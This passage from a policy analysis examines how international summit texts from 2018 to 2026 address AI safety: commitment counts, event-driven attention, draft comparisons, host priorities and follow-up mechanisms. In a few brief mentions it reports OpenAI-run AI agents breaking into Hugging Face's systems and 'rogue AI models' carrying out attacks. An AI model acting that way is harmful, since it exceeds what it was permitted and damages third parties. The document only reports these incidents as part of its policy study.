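Software that analyzes whole sentences should avoid the first two errors. Someone would still have to decide whether job losses, privacy or the Hiroshima process count as AI safety, and that choice changes the results more than any counting error in these lists.

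### Revised totals and unequal promises

Even the totals are less exact than they look. On 18 June 2026, the day after the Evian summit ended, Kirton counted 182 commitments, 14 of them on the safety of minors. By 29 July, he had reduced these to 172 and 10. Both versions put the leaders' documents at 9,161 words, so the change presumably came from the coding. For the short online statement of 2020, one of his tables gives a total of five commitments and another gives 25. His total for Hiroshima has risen from 653 to 698.

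Other members of the group also reach different numbers. Scott writes that AI made up over 85% of the 33 technology commitments at Apulia, which means at least 29, compared with Kirton's 25. She may have counted the whole section on AI, science, technology and innovation, which has 29 commitments in Kirton's list. Bitter claims that the digital share of G7 commitments has grown at every summit since 2009, but Kirton's table shows no digital commitments in 2012, 2014, 2015 or 2020.

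Some cases are hard to classify. Two coders confirmed the sixth Hiroshima commitment as an AI commitment in January 2024, more than seven months after the summit, according to a note beside it. In that sentence, leaders ask ministers to consider "collective approaches in this area" and do not mention AI. Removing it would cut the Hiroshima count from six to five.

A bigger problem is that a count gives every promise the same weight. The Global Governance Program acknowledges this in its manual, and in 2026 it added a simple measure of ambition. A commitment is "high binding" if its verb means doing more than before, such as "adopt", "build" or "enhance", and "low binding" if its verb doesn't, such as "continue" or "reaffirm". Kirton rates 93 of the 172 Evian commitments as high binding, including six of the ten on minors.

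The test is quick to apply, but two coders could rate the same promise differently. At Apulia, for example, the leaders said they would "enhance our regular consultations" on AI. The word "enhance" makes this promise high binding, but under the manual a promise to attend a meeting is low binding.

Evian scores higher under another method used by the same research group. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) compiles assessments in which analysts wrote a few goals for each subject before the summit, then looked for matching passages in the leaders' texts. They gave a B (75%) to the goal of stronger international cooperation on assessing and reducing AI risk, partly because of the request to finance ministers about frontier AI. Based on the same request, they gave a C− to a labour goal on training workers to use AI.

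Almost all of these figures come from one network of researchers in Toronto. The G20 data have some outside input, since teams from Toronto and the Russian Academy of National Economy and Public Administration jointly lead the extraction of commitments, according to *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*. Readers can check the G7's AI count against the lists that Kirton prints. He gives the G20's five AI commitments only as a total, so readers would have to find them in the Johannesburg declaration.

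## Whether mentions follow salient events

News events probably explain only some of what leaders write about AI. By the G7 Research Group's count, G7 leaders made two commitments on AI between 2019 and 2022, then six in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Events probably shaped the Hiroshima text of 2023 and the Evian text of 2026. But leaders also produced detailed texts in 2018 and 2019 with no obvious shock to prompt them, and in the autumn of 2026 leaders at two summits barely reacted to a serious one.

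### Three accounts of how events matter

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on American concern about the environment. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and politicians promise a solution. Enthusiasm fades as people learn what the solution would cost, and eventually another issue draws their attention. The problem still gets somewhat more attention than it did at first, because the agencies and programmes that governments created during the alarm usually survive.

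If summits follow this cycle, a shock should produce a high grade at the next summit and lower grades at later ones, and some mechanism should outlast the leaders' interest. Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that harm a minority and are dull to watch once the alarm passes. Because AI is seldom dull, interest in its dangers might fade more slowly than he would predict.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of US health and transport policy, John Kingdon found that governments act when a recognised problem, a proposal already worked out by specialists, and favourable politics coincide. He called this a "policy window". An event seldom opens one by itself, and some open on a schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal. A yearly summit is a window of this second kind. If Kingdon's account applies to summits, leaders would respond to a shock only if the host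 wanted to act and officials had a proposal ready, so much of the resulting text would predate the shock.

Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that worse could follow, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Its influence depends on whether an organised group is ready to use it. For summits, this suggests that leaders will address the specific harm an event exposed, and that events will have less influence if they happen every few weeks.

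All three wrote about domestic politics in the United States, so these predictions extend their work to summits. The table compares the predictions with the record, using the grades from earlier sections.

| Event | Next summit | What the leaders did | What remained about a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obvious trigger | G7 Charlevoix, June 2018 | Passing mention of safety in a long text on AI | One vague promise on AI; safety absent |
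| No obvious trigger | G20 Osaka, June 2019 | Section of its own | Brief references to the principles |
| ChatGPT, November 2022; letter calling for a pause, March 2023 | G7 Hiroshima, May 2023 | Ordered ministers to start the Hiroshima process | Apulia carried the code forward |
| The same, and the statement on extinction, May 2023 | G20 New Delhi, September 2023 | Passing mention | Passing mention |
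| The same | Bletchley, November 2023 | Section of its own, with a warning of catastrophic harm | Seoul kept safety as one of three goals |
| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | Passing mention | Passing mention at most |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026; US order, 12 June 2026 | G7 Evian, June 2026 | Section of its own, mostly on finance and cybersecurity | Too early |
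| OpenAI agents' intrusion, July 2026 | BRICS New Delhi, September 2026 | Passing mention | Too early |
| The same | Trump–Xi, Washington, September 2026 | Announced a dialogue and an incident channel | Too early; next round planned for November 2026 |
| The same | APEC Shenzhen, November 2026 | Passing mention | Too early |

### One alarm and three summits in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT from the end of March. Prime Minister Kishida of Japan, which held the G7 presidency, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Tokyo on 10 April. At the end of that month the G7's digital ministers agreed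 to hold talks on generative AI, and three weeks later the leaders ordered the Hiroshima process.

Events plausibly had an effect here, because the leaders singled out the technology that had caused the stir. The topics they suggested, such as copyright and transparency, were also common complaints about chatbots that spring. But the host mattered too. Japan had proposed principles for AI development to G7 ministers in 2016 and chaired the G20 when it agreed the Osaka principles in 2019, so its officials had both an interest in the subject and proposals to draw on. The role of these earlier proposals fits Kingdon's account better than Downs's.

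The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published the second well-known warning of that spring on 30 May, nine days after the Hiroshima summit ended. The one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. On 7 June the United Kingdom announced that it would host a summit on AI safety, and in November the countries at Bletchley warned of catastrophic harm. If the statement influenced the Bletchley text, it may have done so mainly by helping to persuade the United Kingdom to host the summit.

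The G20 leaders met in New Delhi between these two summits, after the same events. They mentioned safety only in passing, which is hard to explain if public alarm alone determines what leaders write. The alarm was worldwide, but the G20 had a different host and a wider membership, and its leaders had to reach consensus.

The grades then fell much as Downs would predict. The 2024 texts from Apulia and Seoul still had sections on safety, but by 2025 both the G7 and the AI summits mentioned it only in passing. Digital ministers still reaffirmed the Hiroshima process in 2026, after leaders had lost interest. Leaders were still interested in AI itself, which took up more of the Kananaskis summit than of any other G7 summit, but their concern about its dangers had faded. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 could explain that as well as public fatigue could.

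Some events draw attention away from safety. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and investors sold shares in American chip companies a week later. Most people saw this as news about competition. The release probably changed little in the Paris statement, which EU members had approved by 6 February, but it gave governments another reason to talk about growth.

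### Charlevoix and Osaka

The Charlevoix leaders made 24 commitments on AI in June 2018 without any comparable shock. That spring's biggest technology scandal, the use of Facebook profiles by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, concerned privacy and elections. Preparation explains the commitments better, since G7 ministers had already issued two declarations that the leaders could build on, and Canada, the host, had launched a national AI strategy in 2017.

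The mention of AI safety at the G7's Charlevoix summit in 2018 had no clear trigger. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, but almost any summit would have a trigger if events a year or more old counted. The G20's Osaka principles of 2019 are an even clearer exception, because they are more specific about safety than anything the group's leaders have agreed since, including after ChatGPT's release. At both summits the leaders had existing material to adopt, from their ministers at Charlevoix and from the OECD at Osaka.

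### Two shocks before Evian

Kirton (2026) argues in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that two shocks before the Evian summit together forced the leaders to reconsider their interests in AI governance. The first was Anthropic's Mythos model, which he says alarmed all the leaders by showing how vulnerable their cybersecurity was. The second was the American order of 12 June, three days before the summit opened, which cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. He published this on 16 June, a day before the summit ended, so it is an informed expectation about the summit's text, not evidence of what it contained.

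The leaders' wording supports a link to Mythos. They asked the G7 cyber expert group to share more information "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models", a phrase that Bitter quotes. Leaders rarely give a reason like this. The request also matches the harm that experts feared. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), they worried that a model built to find flaws in code could strengthen attacks on the systems it was meant to protect. The G7's digital ministers had covered both cybersecurity and biological threats in May, and the leaders kept only cybersecurity. Birkland would expect this selection, although cybersecurity may simply have suited a text about growth and finance better.

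The June order, by contrast, led the leaders to discuss access for "trusted partners", but that idea did not reach their texts. Three days were probably too few to negotiate new wording among seven governments. Accounts of the order vary. Kirton calls it an executive order against anyone connected to other G7 members, while Bitter writes that the government told Anthropic to suspend two models. Business Standard describes brief export controls on foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bitter may have merged the order with Anthropic's decision to shut the models down for everyone.

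Even the lunch with company heads may have had less to do with these shocks than it seems. Kirton notes one precedent, a formal session with internet executives at the 2011 Deauville summit, which France also hosted.

### The July 2026 intrusion as a test

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case is a good test because it fits Birkland's definition fairly well. It was sudden and public, had an identifiable victim, and suggested that worse could follow. Several summits were already scheduled.

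Within weeks, G20 technology ministers meeting in North Carolina unanimously endorsed the Carolina Principles, American guidelines for light regulation. Ignorance of the danger does not explain the endorsement. Business Standard reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said after the meeting that a recent series of attacks by rogue AI models required governments to prepare together. She added that it is hard for so many countries to agree on a subject like AI.

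BRICS leaders met on 12 September, about two months after the intrusion. The Hiroshima leaders had about as much time after the pause letter of March 2023, so lack of time is a weak excuse. In the passages Mint quotes, the BRICS leaders mention AI's "potential risks" in general terms and describe only one in any detail, that AI models might misappropriate or misrepresent knowledge, heritage and cultural values. That is a real concern for countries with little presence in the training data, but it is unrelated to agents attacking a company.

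Four months later, on 19 November, APEC leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook, which named no AI danger in its list of digital risks, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). ABC Color observed that the leaders' meeting drew less attention than the first three-way meeting of Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin, held the same day.

 

This shock might have had less effect because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so many BRICS and APEC governments could treat it as an American problem. Governments that wanted to respond could also do so elsewhere. Supporters of the Paris Call of 9 November asked for better incident reporting, and the United States and China dealt with incidents between themselves.

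### The US–China incident channel

After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions of the announcement. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "AI" and "in November 2026".

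These were parallel announcements, so they are not a communiqué in the sense used so far. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the visit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The arrangement still comes close to the fourth step of the scale, because it has a task, a date for the next meeting and people in charge. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round, according to UDN.

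The July intrusion is a plausible cause, since a line for reporting incidents is an obvious remedy after such a case. But the meeting had been planned before the intrusion. Trump invited Xi on 14 May to visit on 24 September, according to *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Before the visit, officials in New York discussed early warnings about AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Kelly and colleagues write that US officials also announced plans for the line before the leaders met. The dates do not show whether those officials began work because of the intrusion or had been considering the idea since May.

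In November, officials were still talking about setting up the channel. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. UDN reported that both governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. A scheduled meeting is more than most summit texts on AI have produced, but it does not prove that either side can yet send or receive an alert.

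Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included this. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what they would cover or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails.

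Governments may also have little information to share through the channel, because a government cannot warn others of an incident until it learns of the incident itself. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing agency has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies.

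The two leaders' meetings show why an event might affect a bilateral deal but go unmentioned in a communiqué. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports, yet he agreed to guardrails with one other country. An incident channel requires only two governments to agree and does not restrict what their companies build. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so they could discuss the channel there even if the G20 declaration omits it.

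### Why timing cannot prove cause

Hosts set summit dates long before anyone knows what AI companies will do, so an event in the weeks before a summit may be a coincidence. Such coincidences have become more likely. The four weeks before the Shenzhen summit alone included two possible triggers: the Paris Call and the technology outages in the United States, mentioned by KJZZ, that had led Trump to replace his cyber director. If every summit follows an event, there are no summits without one for comparison.

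The choice of event is also a matter of judgment. The table lists none for the Seoul summit of 21 May 2024, but OpenAI had released GPT-4o eight days earlier. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as one of the company's heads of safety research, then accused it of putting products before safety. Anyone who starts with a strong text and looks for its cause will usually find one. A fairer test would choose events by a fixed rule, such as a sharp rise in news coverage within 90 days of a summit, before reading the leaders' texts.

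Sometimes a warning precedes a summit because it was written for that summit. The first full International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit had commissioned, came out on 29 January 2025 so that governments would have it for the Paris summit. Rapid progress in AI can also produce both alarming events and leaders' interest, without either causing the other.

Drafting schedules make some causal claims less plausible than others. Officials had been negotiating the Evian text for months, so an order issued three days before the summit was unlikely to reshape it, but a model released that spring could have. The Miami declaration may be the best natural test. Sherpas held their second drafting session at the end of June 2026, after Mythos and the American order but about two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the June draft lacked a passage on AI incidents and a later draft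 contained one, that would be much stronger evidence that the intrusion affected the text than the sequence of dates alone.

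## What drafts, refusals and host priorities reveal

Unlike dates alone, drafts and refusals can show who wanted a passage included or left out. The record on AI safety is incomplete, but suggests that powerful governments seldom had to remove safety wording from a finished draft. In Paris and New Delhi, the drafts already contained little of it when governments decided whether to sign. In 2026, the most powerful sceptic hosted the G20.

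### Paris: two refusals with different reasons

In a speech at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that excessive regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off, and he complained that foreign governments were tightening their rules for American technology companies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, presents the speech and the refusal to sign as parts of the same argument. That reading is reasonable, but Vance did not say which clauses of the statement his government could not accept.

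A British government spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the harder questions AI raises for national security. Asked whether London was following Washington, the prime minister's office said it was not aware of the American reasons. The United Kingdom did support other summit initiatives on sustainable AI and cybersecurity.

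The British government said the text was too weak on security, while Vance said governments were already too worried about safety. Whether a missing signature was a vote against AI safety depends on what the government objected to.

Researchers and companies were also divided, and some criticised the summit more than the refusals. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, said the meeting had missed an opportunity to take AI's major risks seriously. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to pay more attention to security risks. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that the United Kingdom was undercutting its credibility on safe AI. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the British refusal because it was worried about the industry's growing need for energy.

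President Macron answered the Americans by insisting that AI needed rules to advance. But he and Vance had fairly similar views on growth. Macron had spent much of the summit promoting investment, including €109 billion for AI in France, and had promised to simplify European regulation.

EU governments had approved the statement five days before Vance spoke, so neither refusal removed a safety passage from it. France may have weakened earlier drafts in the hope of an American signature, since Trump had returned to office in January, but the United States didn't sign.

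### New Delhi: nine days and one comma

A year later, the Council of the European Union circulated a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration to a working party of its member states. The document is dated 10 February 2026, nine days before the participants gathered to issue the declaration. The table compares the draft with the final text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

| Subject | Draft of 10 February | Final text |
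|---|---|---|
| Security | Participants recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and of understanding its "potential security aspects" | Identical |
| Who should act | "Industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that "enable innovation" | Identical |
| Trusted AI Commons | A "voluntary and non-binding" platform | Identical |
| Risk | Neither "risk" nor "safety" occurs | Neither occurs |
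| International cooperation | "We will work to fostering shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty" | "Fostering" corrected to "foster" |
| Follow-up | Participants "look forward to continued cooperation"; no body, date or next summit | Identical |

Apart from filling in the number and names of the signatories, the editors only corrected two errors, changed one word to British spelling and added a comma. Any government that asked for stronger wording on safety in those nine days did not get it.

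The comparison does not show who kept safety out, because the draft was already marked "revised" and the real bargaining had happened earlier. A few awkward phrases may be left over from that bargaining. "Work to fostering" probably comes from someone replacing the start of the sentence without adjusting the verb. Most drafters would write "security risks" rather than "potential security aspects", so a delegation may have objected to "risks". Only an earlier draft could confirm that.

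Britain and the United States, which had both refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Britain's endorsement is hard to reconcile with its 2025 explanation for refusing, because the declaration offers less clarity on global governance than the Paris statement and does not mention national security. The British government may have changed its standards, or it may have had reasons in 2025 that it chose not to give. The American endorsement is easier to understand, since almost everything in the declaration is voluntary and the participants repeatedly defer to national law or sovereignty.

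### The American request to the G20

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 with three published priorities, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20* (2026): less regulation, affordable and secure energy supplies, and innovation in AI and other emerging technologies. It made its clearest demand on AI on 1 September 2026, as technology ministers gathered in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. A White House official said that Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, points out that this demand was about institutions. Washington was mainly asking governments not to create bodies that could write AI rules, rather than proposing weaker rules.

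Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and "public trust and safety". The next day, the ministers agreed on a statement and on separate guidelines, the Carolina Principles. Business Standard and Infocom report that, under the principles, members should avoid creating new regulatory bodies. But the published text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), contains no such sentence. In the nearest passages, the G20 asks governments to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot handle, neither of which would prevent a government from setting up an AI agency.

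The reports may reflect what American officials told journalists, or Washington may have dropped the demand to get everyone's agreement. Either way, the host got a text that favors its position but omits the ban it had asked for.

The 24 principles do not mention AI by name. All of them follow the words "We aim to" rather than "We will". The word "safety" does not appear, and "risk" or "risks" appears four times, once in a sentence that asks governments to weigh risks against opportunities only "where appropriate". The ministers do want governments to "build public trust", which partly echoes Canada's phrase, but they may have written that without prompting from Ottawa.

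In their longer statement, the G20 ministers (2026) support "risk-based approaches" and policies that protect people from risks. They use "safety" once, in a passage about using AI to compare test data between trading partners. On the quality of AI models, they write that consumers "will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. Consumers can stop using a chatbot that gives poor answers, but their choices don't protect a hospital or a bank from someone who attacks it with a model it never bought.

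The ministers also "acknowledge" the Osaka AI principles. This is weaker than the leaders' earlier reaffirmations, but they kept the reference even though the host had little interest in it. A companion text on AI skills, published by the G20 Research Group, also refers to the principles.

The United States had barred South Africa, one of the G20's 21 members, from the year's meetings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nevertheless said that all of the G20 had endorsed the principles, and Infocom says all 20 members did. The ministers' opening words were more careful: "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill".

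### Sector rules, fast adoption and their critics

The ministers argue for sector rules by citing existing regulators' expertise, enforcement tools and understanding of risk. An aviation authority, for example, understands how aircraft fail and can ground them, so it can probably judge an AI system in a cockpit better than a new general AI agency could. The ministers also want new rules to fill gaps instead of duplicating protections.

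Delay also does harm. If a regulator holds back a reliable diagnostic tool for two years, some patients will be diagnosed late, and nobody will record that as a harm caused by regulation. The principles ask governments to consider this "opportunity cost", though only "among other factors". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Lutnick argues that the ministers' statement gives entrepreneurs the confidence to invest.

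Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, told reporters at the meeting that governments should "regulate practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. He thought companies should be responsible for developing the technology safely. Nvidia profits when others adopt AI quickly, but his rule has an advantage, because governments are bad at predicting which dangers will materialise.

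The rule is less convincing for severe harms, because proof comes only after people have been hurt. It also may not produce the result Huang wants. The July intrusion at Hugging Face did actual harm, and no regulator of medicine, aviation or banking was responsible for preventing it. A general-purpose model belongs to no single sector, so it can be left outside every regulator's remit. The principles allow new rules for such gaps, but the ministers did not mention this one.

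European reservations were more about coordination than wording. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission warned about rogue models but could still join the consensus because the ministers had included respect for each member's own laws. The EU's AI Act stays in force whatever the G20 recommends.

Some of the pressure for international oversight came from industry. Infocom reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said international standards and oversight were needed, particularly for cyber risks. Business Standard lists Altman among the executives who backed Washington's hands-off approach. He could want light rules at home and a common standard abroad without contradiction, but the White House had asked members not to create an international overseer. That same week, according to Stan, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial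 regulators across countries, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

China had its own reason to be wary of the word "safety". Days before the ministers agreed, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its strongest models from China. If officials in Beijing saw safety as a pretext for denying access, a text without the word would have suited them as well as it suited Washington.

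### From Atlanta to Miami

The G20 foreign ministers ended their Atlanta meeting without agreeing on a joint text. According to the Los Angeles Times' *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (2026), diplomats said that a chair's statement had long been the plan because members were so divided over Ukraine, Iran, tariffs and the South China Sea. They did not list AI among the disputes.

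The summary in News' *G20 foreign ministers conclude Atlanta meeting with focus on energy security* (2026) covers energy, shipping routes, critical minerals, food and Ebola, but not AI safety. No other member could have vetoed a passage on AI safety in a chair's statement. Foreign ministers were perhaps not the obvious people to address it, but the same could be said of Ebola, which the summary includes.

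A smaller dispute in Atlanta did concern AI. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and his counterparts from Australia, India and Japan issued a joint statement that refers six times to "Super Intelligence", the name Trump had ordered his government to use for AI. The three allies accepted the word, but each use has an asterisk leading to a footnote that defines it as artificial intelligence in their countries. The new name makes later texts harder to search, because "superintelligence" has long meant a hypothetical system far more capable than people, and a sentence about its benefits could now be about ordinary software.

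The G20 leaders had not issued their Miami declaration by 4 December. That day, РИА Новости's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) quoted Marat Berdyev, the Russian ambassador responsible for the G20, as saying that the draft was at an advanced stage despite the dispute over trade. Осколкова (2026), in *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20*, dates the last round of talks to 11 and 12 December, just before the leaders meet. Business Standard reported in September that the leaders would be asked to adopt the Carolina Principles. If they do, it will matter how strongly the verb they choose commits them to the principles.

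The accounts of these talks come from interested parties. Berdyev presents Russia as a helpful mediator with concrete solutions. He does not mention AI, perhaps because members had settled the passage or because his interviewers were more interested in tariffs. The two delegates who spoke to Patrick in June were hostile to the American hosts, and one accused them of wanting "a pretty backdrop" for a photograph of Trump and Xi. Neither the White House nor the State Department had replied to Patrick's questions when he published.

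Those delegates said that the United States wanted to narrow the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". Their list omits AI, although it was one of the presidency's three published priorities. The delegates may have had no complaint about AI, or the Americans may have kept it for the technology ministers. People leak what angers them, and AI safety seems not to have angered anyone enough to leak details about it.

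### Host or veto?

Safety language may be weak because the host does not want anything stronger, or because a powerful member would block it. In the second case, the host may leave the subject out because it expects an objection.

The G20 in 2026 shows how much a host can do alone. The United States cut the agenda, excluded South Africa, the previous host, and did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to Miami. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* argues that South Africa's exclusion broke up the troika of successive presidencies and left the group more dependent on the current host.

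The same article also shows that the United States, as host, could decide what the G20 discussed more easily than what it concluded. China had its objections to several paragraphs recorded in the finance ministers' statement, and trade ministers did not agree on American proposals about forced labour and excess industrial capacity.

The 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg helps test whether American objections explain weak language on AI safety, because the United States, the most likely objector, was absent. According to Dawn, the leaders' declaration includes language on climate change that US officials had said they would oppose. The declaration mentions AI safety only in passing. An American veto cannot easily explain that, since the other members were willing to defy Washington on a subject they cared about. South Africa's priority for AI was development in Africa, and no other member seems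 to have insisted on saying more about safety.

The check is imperfect. South Africa described the declaration as the result of a year's work, so negotiators may have trimmed the AI passage months earlier with American views in mind. China and Russia also still took part in the negotiations. But the climate passages went through the same long process and stayed in the text.

The APEC summit in Shenzhen is the best evidence for the veto, because China, the host, publicly proposed more on unsafe AI than the leaders adopted. China's proposal may have been partly for show, though.

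Comparing the four summits where both positions are reasonably clear suggests that safety needs a willing host and the absence of a determined objector.

| Summit | Did the host push for safety? | Did a powerful government resist? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes; it chose the theme | No public sign of it | A warning of catastrophic harm |
| Johannesburg, 2025 | Not as a priority | The likeliest objector was absent | Passing mention |
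| Paris, 2025 | Only as one theme among several | Yes, by refusing to sign | Passing mention |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | Yes, in its proposal | Yes, the United States | Passing mention |

Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and the second column relies partly on what hosts said about themselves. Governments also take different positions depending on which countries they are negotiating with. Canada argued for safety in Chapel Hill, but its own G7 summit a year earlier had produced a text about adoption that Trump supported. France wrote little on frontier risks for the Paris summit of 2025, then led the Paris Call of November 2026. If both governments held back earlier because they wanted every major power to sign, the possibility of a veto was enough to limit what those texts said about safety.

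The 2026 G20 summit in Miami will not show whether vetoes or host priorities better explain why declarations leave out AI safety, because the United States is both the host and the member most likely to object. The United Kingdom takes over the G20 in 2027, when the United States will be an ordinary member again. If the British draft includes a passage on AI safety and the final declaration doesn't, a veto will be the better explanation. If the first draft leaves the subject out, the host will have made that choice itself.

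## What happened between summits

Most of the safety work that leaders started in 2023 and 2024 continued after they stopped mentioning it in their communiqués, though some changed direction. The table tracks five mechanisms to late 2026. Their published reports describe their output in much more detail than their finances.

| Mechanism | Task | Who runs it | Output by late 2026 | Later mention by leaders |
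|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Publish organisations' own accounts of how they manage AI risks | OECD | 60 reports from about 44 organisations | G7 in 2025, but not in 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI | A British government institute and a Canadian research institute | Editions in 2025 and 2026, with shorter updates | Not named at New Delhi, 2026 |
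| Network of AI safety institutes | Agree on how to test advanced AI | Ten members, with the UK as coordinator | Guidance for outside testers | G7 dropped the institutes in 2025 |
| Seoul company pledge | Set risk thresholds and stay below them | Each company | Companies' own safety frameworks | Paris participants noted it in 2025 |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Assess AI every year and discuss its governance | United Nations | Two reports and one dialogue | Paris participants backed the plan in 2025 |

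### The reporting framework for the Hiroshima code

In March 2024 the G7's digital ministers met in Trento, Italy, and committed to monitoring how organisations apply the Hiroshima code. Their working group then asked the OECD to design a framework for this, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The G7 leaders backed the plan at Apulia that June. After a pilot, the OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Organisations answer questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers in full.

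Nineteen organisations took part in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By late November 2026 the OECD's list had grown to 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years, while Amazon has reported only once. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer appears by name.

Many of the others have little to do with frontier AI. They include the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory, which has reported twice.

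The list also suggests that holding the G7 presidency affects whether a country's organisations report. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France hosted the G7 and promoted a new version of the framework. Japan, which began the Hiroshima process, supplied nine of the 25 reports in 2025. The list has no British or Italian organisations, although Italy held the presidency when the G7 commissioned the framework.

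The OECD (2026) launched the new version on 28 May, alongside the digital ministers' meeting in Paris. It is simpler, has separate questions for companies that build models and companies that only use them, and covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The OECD designed it with small and medium-sized firms particularly in mind. It named 55 organisations that had pledged to report, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list by late November, even though filling in a form is about the easiest promise an organisation can make on AI safety. Others may follow, since there is no final deadline.

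The OECD states that it does not review or verify the answers, and that its "brand" for participants does not certify that they comply with the code. The brand fulfils a promise the G7 leaders made at Apulia, but it rewards reporting rather than safe conduct. The OECD's analysis of the first reports found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), but this finding also relied on the organisations' unverified accounts of themselves.

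In their 2025 Kananaskis statement, the G7 leaders promised to raise awareness of the framework. They also planned to work with developing countries through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, made up of governments that support the process. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers commended the revised framework and welcomed the Friends Group's growth among developing countries, but the leaders mentioned neither at Evian that year.

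### A scientific report with one main sponsor

The countries at Bletchley also mandated a scientific report on general-purpose AI. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts contribute to the report and control its content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser.

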